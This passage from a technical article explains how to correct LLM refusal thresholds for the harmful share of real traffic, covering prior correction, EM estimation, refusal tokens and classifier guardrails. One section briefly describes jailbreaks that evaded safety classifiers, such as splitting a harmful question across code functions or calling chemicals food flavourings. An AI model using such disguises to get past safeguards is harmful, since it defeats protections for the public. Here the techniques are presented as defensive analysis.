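A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same benign data with different shares of refusals, then measure H and F on harmful and borderline requests at several cut-offs on the probability of refusing. If the mix moved only the threshold, all the copies would lie on one ROC curve and rank the requests in the same order. If the mix acts by changing the hidden states at the end of the template, restoring the original model's states there should also return H and F to their starting values. If this restored H but left F unchanged, the mix would have changed discrimination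 too.

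## Correcting the threshold for the mix in real traffic

If the training mix mainly sets how readily a model refuses, a developer can also adjust the refusal threshold after training, without building a new mix. There is usually a reason to do so, because harmful requests made up a fifth to a half of the training data in many of the experiments described so far, but may make up 1% or less of real traffic.

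When 1% of requests are harmful, the earlier example model, with a d' of 2.5 and a threshold suited to an even mix, makes about 1,046 false refusals and 89 correct ones in 10,000 requests, so only 8% of its refusals are correct. When 0.1% of requests are harmful, fewer than 1% of its refusals are correct.

This calculation assumes that benign requests in traffic are as hard to recognise as those in the training data, but most are much easier. Llama 2 refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. With that false refusal rate and the same hit rate, about 95% of refusals would be correct if 1% of requests were harmful. Most correction methods still assume label shift, in which the proportions of harmful and benign requests change but the kinds of request within each class stay the same.

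### How much real traffic is harmful?

Published estimates come mainly from automatic moderation tools, which give different results. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages as toxic and Detoxify, another classifier, flagged 8.12%. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both.

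The same OpenAI tool flagged 3.08% of user messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of conversations, and 2.9% in *ShareChat* (2025), which covers several chatbot platforms. These figures don't measure the share of requests that a model should refuse. In WildChat, 88.5% of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual, and developers differ on whether to allow such content. The other flagged messages make up only about 0.7% of WildChat messages. The tools also miss harm. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that a manual review of sample conversations found many potentially harmful ones that OpenAI's tool had not flagged.

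Narrower categories are much rarer. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described below, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). Many of those messages need a supportive answer, so they shouldn't be counted as requests to refuse.

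The base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 0.1%, depending on the definition. The log prior odds at those rates are −2.2 and −6.9, a difference of 4.7. This is slightly more than the whole correction from an even training mix to 1% harmful traffic.

### Correcting for a known mix

If a developer knows both proportions, the correction is simple. Let p be a classifier's probability that a request is harmful, π the harmful share of its training data and π′ the harmful share of traffic. The corrected probability p′ satisfies

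log[p′/(1 − p′)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + log[π′/(1 − π′)] − log[π/(1 − π)]

This is the two-class version of a formula that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker called well known in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). It replaces the old prior odds with the new ones and keeps the evidence from the request.

If 50% of the training data is harmful but only 1% of real traffic is, the correction subtracts 4.60 from every request's log-odds of being harmful. A request with a 90% probability of being harmful drops to 8%, and only requests that started above 99% stay above 50%. If 20% of the training data is harmful, the correction subtracts 3.21 and the equivalent cut-off is 96%.

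Menon and colleagues describe two ways to make this correction. The first subtracts τ log π(y) from the trained network's score for each class y, where π(y) is that class's share of the training data. Setting τ = 1 removes the training prior completely, and the developer can then add the log prior for real traffic. Neural networks are often overconfident or underconfident, so a unit of their log-odds may not correspond to a unit of evidence. Developers can tune τ on held-out data to account for this.

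The second puts the offset in the training loss. For an example whose correct reply is a refusal, the loss becomes

log[1 + (π(answer)/π(refuse))^τ × exp(f(answer) − f(refuse))]

where f is the network's score for each option. If refusals make up 5% of the data and τ = 1, the ratio is 19, so the network has to score refusing higher by an extra ln 19, or 2.9, to get the same loss. After training, the developer uses f without any adjustment. The scores then suit an even mix, and replacing the ratio with one that also includes the traffic proportions would make them suit real traffic.

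For simple models with a convex loss, the two methods should give the same answer, but large networks may reach different solutions with each. Menon and colleagues prefer their loss to class weights because its offset explicitly requires a wider margin for the rarer class, while weights have little effect once a network fits all its training data, as Byrd and Lipton found.

Both methods need the prior that the network learned. *Prior2Posterior* recommends estimating it from the network's average prediction instead of using the nominal class share. In 12 tests of ten existing image classification methods, this raised accuracy by a usually small amount, between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points.

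### Estimating an unknown mix

When nobody has labelled the traffic, the developer has to infer π′ from the classifier's outputs. Saerens and colleagues do this by repeated re-weighting, a form of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with π′ equal to the training share π.
2. Correct the probability for every request in the traffic sample, using the formula above.
3. Set π′ to the average of the corrected probabilities.
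4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π′ stops changing.

If an ideal classifier with a d' of 2.5 is trained on an even mix and applied to traffic that is 1% harmful, the estimated harmful share falls from 50% to 16% after one round and to 7% after two, then approaches 1% with further rounds.

Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different proportions of the two classes. When one class made up 10% of a set, the average estimate of its share was 14.7%. Using these estimates to adjust the predictions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share. An imperfect estimate can therefore improve decisions, but 10% was the lowest share they tried, and an error of almost five points would be nearly five times as large as a true share of 1%.

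The older alternative needs only yes-or-no decisions. If a classifier flags a share R of traffic, then R = π′H + (1 − π′)F, which rearranges to

π′ = (R − F) / (H − F)

In the experiment by Saerens and colleagues, this method was less accurate than EM, estimating 18.1% for a true share of 10%, but it doesn't need the classifier's probabilities to be right. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended the method to modern classifiers with any number of classes and proved that its estimates converge on the true proportions as the samples grow. The method requires that each class has the same content in the traffic as in the labelled data, that every class in the traffic also appears in the labelled data, and that the table of predictions against true labels is invertible. With two classes, the last condition means that H and F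 differ.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful requests (H = 0.90), 10% of benign requests (F = 0.10) and 10.8% of all traffic. The estimated base rate of harmful requests is (0.108 − 0.10)/0.80, or 1%. If F is really 0.105 and 1% of traffic is still harmful, the classifier flags 11.3% of requests, and a developer who believes F is 0.10 estimates a base rate of 1.6%. If F is really 0.09, the developer's estimate is −0.2%, which is impossible. When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false, so a small error in F can shift the estimate by more than the true base rate.

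Estimating F to within half a percentage point takes about 14,000 labelled benign requests. With the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, the margin of error would be almost four points. Using a stricter threshold, at which the ideal classifier has an H of 0.28 and an F of 0.001, reduces the standard error of the estimated base rate from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.1 with the same 14,000 requests. The best threshold for estimating the base rate need not be the one the developer uses for refusals.

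### Corrections under simulated shifts

Iqbal and colleagues tested how well such corrections work with current models. Most were either typed decision models, which return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text, or the language models that some of these are based on. The models classified user intents, questions, financial news and hateful posts, so none of the tasks involved refusal. The researchers resampled labelled test sets to change the class proportions while keeping each class's content the same.

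Calibration error is roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For Jev, a commercial typed decision model, EM without labels reduced this error by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hateful posts. It made no clear difference on the other three datasets.

Most of the error had causes other than the shift. On hateful posts, the closest of these tasks to refusal, Jev's average error under shift was 27.1 points without correction and 25.4 with EM. Rescaling the probabilities with labelled examples before applying EM reduced the error to 7.1. A developer who corrects only for the class proportions may therefore leave most of the error in place.

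EM also failed when it started from the true class proportions. On financial news, this raised Jev's error from 10.7 points to 17.2, whereas starting from Jev's average prediction reduced it to 8.9. Jev's average probability for the neutral class was 41%, although 59.5% of the items were neutral. EM treats any gap between the starting proportions and the model's average prediction as a change in the data, so when it started from the true proportions, it corrected for Jev's bias as if the data had shifted. For refusals, this suggests starting from the model's average refusal probability on a sample with the old mix, not from the share of refusals in its training set.

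Another failure came from probabilities of exactly zero, which no re-weighting can change. Jev gave the correct option a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The researchers also chose a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of predictions before the shift, and checked how many accepted predictions were wrong afterwards. The error rate hardly changed on average across many moderate shifts, but one shift raised it by 35 percentage points for one model, and another raised it by 22 points for Jev. The average is less reassuring for refusals than it looks, because these shifts varied randomly around the original proportions, while refusal training usually errs in one direction, towards too many harmful examples.

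### Giving a language model an adjustable threshold

A chat model that writes its refusals as ordinary text has no single probability to compare with a threshold. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) provides one by putting a special token before each refusal in the training data and a different one before each answer. The model learns to predict one of these tokens first, and then to write a reply that matches it. Once the model is deployed, the developer reads the refusal token's probability and inserts that token whenever the probability exceeds a chosen threshold T.

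This makes the decision almost the same as the plain classifier's. Adding −4.60 to the refusal token's score would correct for the change from an even mix to 1% harmful traffic without retraining. Jain and colleagues mostly vary T instead and measure the resulting error rates, which is safer because the probability may be poorly calibrated. They point out that developers otherwise change the balance of refusals in the training data and retrain, sometimes many times.

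They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, then tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 it should answer. Changing T changed both the hit rate and the false refusal rate, which produced a measured ROC curve for a single model. When the training data also included about 1,000 borderline examples with helpful answers, the model trained with the token had a better curve than one trained without the token.

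The method also allows a different threshold for each kind of refusal. Jain and colleagues trained another version with five refusal tokens, one each for safety, incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, requests the model can't carry out, and requests that treat it as human. Suppressing one token reduced refusals of that kind. A developer could use this to be strict about weapons and relaxed about insults, although CoCoNot has only one safety category. The token doesn't guarantee a matching reply, so the researchers still used a judge model to count refusals.

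Separate classifiers are easier to adjust because they produce a score instead of writing the reply. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adding them raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the threshold for the first two so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat. They count an attack as a "serious vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

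| System | Flagged in production | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

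These percentages include correct flags, so they are upper limits on false flags as a share of traffic. They also put an upper limit on the base rate. If the last system catches at least half of the harmful exchanges about these weapons, such exchanges make up at most 1 in 1,000 of all exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't come from the new design. The table suggests the newer systems resist attacks better at similar flag rates, although the final system's apparent lead over the two before it depends on a single discovered vulnerability.

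The first two rows also show why a threshold should be set on the traffic it will be used on. Both systems refused 0.1% of WildChat, but they flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic.

The final system has two thresholds. A linear probe on the model's internal states checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which averages the scores of the probe and a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing time, so the probe's threshold can be very low. The first stage also raises the proportion of harmful exchanges in the second. If 0.1% of all exchanges are harmful and the probe passes on nearly all of them, about 1.8% of the exchanges that reach the second stage are harmful.

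### When the requests in each class change

Label shift is a natural assumption if the sender's intent determines the label. If more of the users are burglars, a question about locks is more likely to come from a burglar, even if burglars and locksmiths word their questions as before. If the label depends only on the text, as judged by a policy, the right reply to a given question doesn't depend on who else is using the service. Prior correction then only changes how the model treats requests it can't classify confidently.

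In practice the content of both classes changes too. The subject of benign requests can by itself greatly change how often they are flagged. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), a detector of harmful requests running on Qwen3-8B flagged 0.47% of harmless legal questions, 4.5% of harmless medical questions and 12.13% of harmless cybersecurity questions. Suppose a developer measured F on the legal questions, and users then switched to the cybersecurity ones. With a hit rate of 90%, the confusion-matrix formula would give a base rate of 13%, although no request was harmful.

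The hit rate at a fixed false refusal rate also depends on the kind of benign prompts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) set four safety classifiers' thresholds so that each flagged 1% of benign prompts. When the benign prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source. When they were XSTest's benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, it caught only 15% to 31%. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in every combination of benign and harmful prompts, so a better classifier can greatly reduce this problem.

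Attackers change the harmful class deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that got past the older classifiers by scattering a harmful question across functions in a piece of code, or by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Disguises like these also make the model less accurate. Two attacks that combined such methods cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

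Successful disguises would also bias an automatic correction. In the earlier example, with 1% harmful traffic, suppose new attacks reduce H from 0.90 to 0.50. The classifier now flags 10.4% of traffic instead of 10.8%, and the formula's estimate of the base rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. A system that kept adjusting its threshold to this estimate would become more permissive as attackers started to succeed.

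Refusals can change the mix. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users send a harmful request and the rest send a benign one, and the model refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 990 of the benign ones. If each refused attacker tries three more times and each refused benign user rephrases once, the harmful share of all requests rises from 1% to 3.3%. The retries will also be worded differently from the first attempts. A base rate measured under one threshold may therefore not hold under another.

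Developers also change which requests count as harmful or benign when they change their policies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that moderation datasets often reflect their creators' labelling policy rather than that of the developer using them. If a new policy permits a whole subject, no single offset can produce the right behaviour, because the model has to become less likely to refuse requests on that subject relative to other requests. The developer needs new labels, or at least a separate threshold for that subject.

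Estimating the base rate at several cut-offs partly checks the label shift assumption. If the content of each class hasn't changed, the formula should give the same base rate at every cut-off, apart from sampling error. Clearly different or negative estimates mean that something besides the mix has changed. The check can miss some changes, such as attacks that score exactly like benign requests.

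A developer can also test in advance whether a threshold still works when the content changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect cyber misuse. It chooses thresholds on data in which the harmless prompts likely to cause false alarms are unrelated to coding, then tests them on data in which such prompts are all about coding.

### Thresholds that don't match the base rate

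Even a perfect estimate of the base rate doesn't settle where the threshold should be, because the two errors differ in cost. Combining the prior correction with the cost ratio derived earlier gives a rule for a classifier's original probability p. It should refuse if

log[p/(1 − p)] > log[π/(1 − π)] − log[π′/(1 − π′)] + log[cost of a false refusal / cost of harmful compliance]

For an even training mix and 1% harmful traffic, the first two terms add up to 4.60, and the earlier cost ratio of 99 to 1 cancels this exactly. Correcting only for the base rate would undo a trade-off the developer may have chosen on purpose.

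The table compares several aims for the same model, with a d' of 2.5 and an even training mix, at a base rate of 1%.

| Aim | Cut-off on p | H | F | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at least 95% of harmful requests | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Keep the original threshold | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Minimise cost, with harmful compliance 20 times as bad | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 20% |
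| Refuse at most 1% of benign requests | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 36% |
| Make the fewest errors | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.001 | 74% |

The share of refusals that are correct can be low even when the threshold is well placed. For this model, a low share is unavoidable if the developer wants to catch most harmful requests. Only a better ability to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones would improve both the share of refusals that are correct and the share of harmful requests caught.

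The first and fourth aims don't require an estimate of the base rate, which is useful when the base rate is so uncertain. Anthropic's 0.1% limit on WildChat refusals is close to the fourth aim, except that it counts all refusals. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, pursue the first aim by setting a maximum share of attacks that a guardrail may miss and then letting through as many benign requests as possible.

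Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model that follows a system prompt to block or allow each request. They adjust the prompt rather than setting a cut-off because many hosted models don't provide the token probabilities a cut-off requires. In the simpler of their two methods, an optimiser writes a set of candidate prompts. The researchers then count the attacks that each prompt misses in a separate labelled sample and compute an upper confidence limit on its true miss rate. Among the prompts whose limit is low enough, they choose the one that allows the most benign requests. The second method also uses the results to rewrite prompts, which helps when none of the original candidates qualifies.

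Certifying a low miss rate takes a lot of data. A single prompt must catch all of 299 test attacks to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of attacks. With 20 candidate prompts, the correction for testing more than one raises this number to 597. On four datasets covering attempts to hijack a model's instructions or extract private information, the chosen prompts stayed within their limits on new test examples. The guarantee applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the labelled sample, so a new kind of attack requires a new sample.
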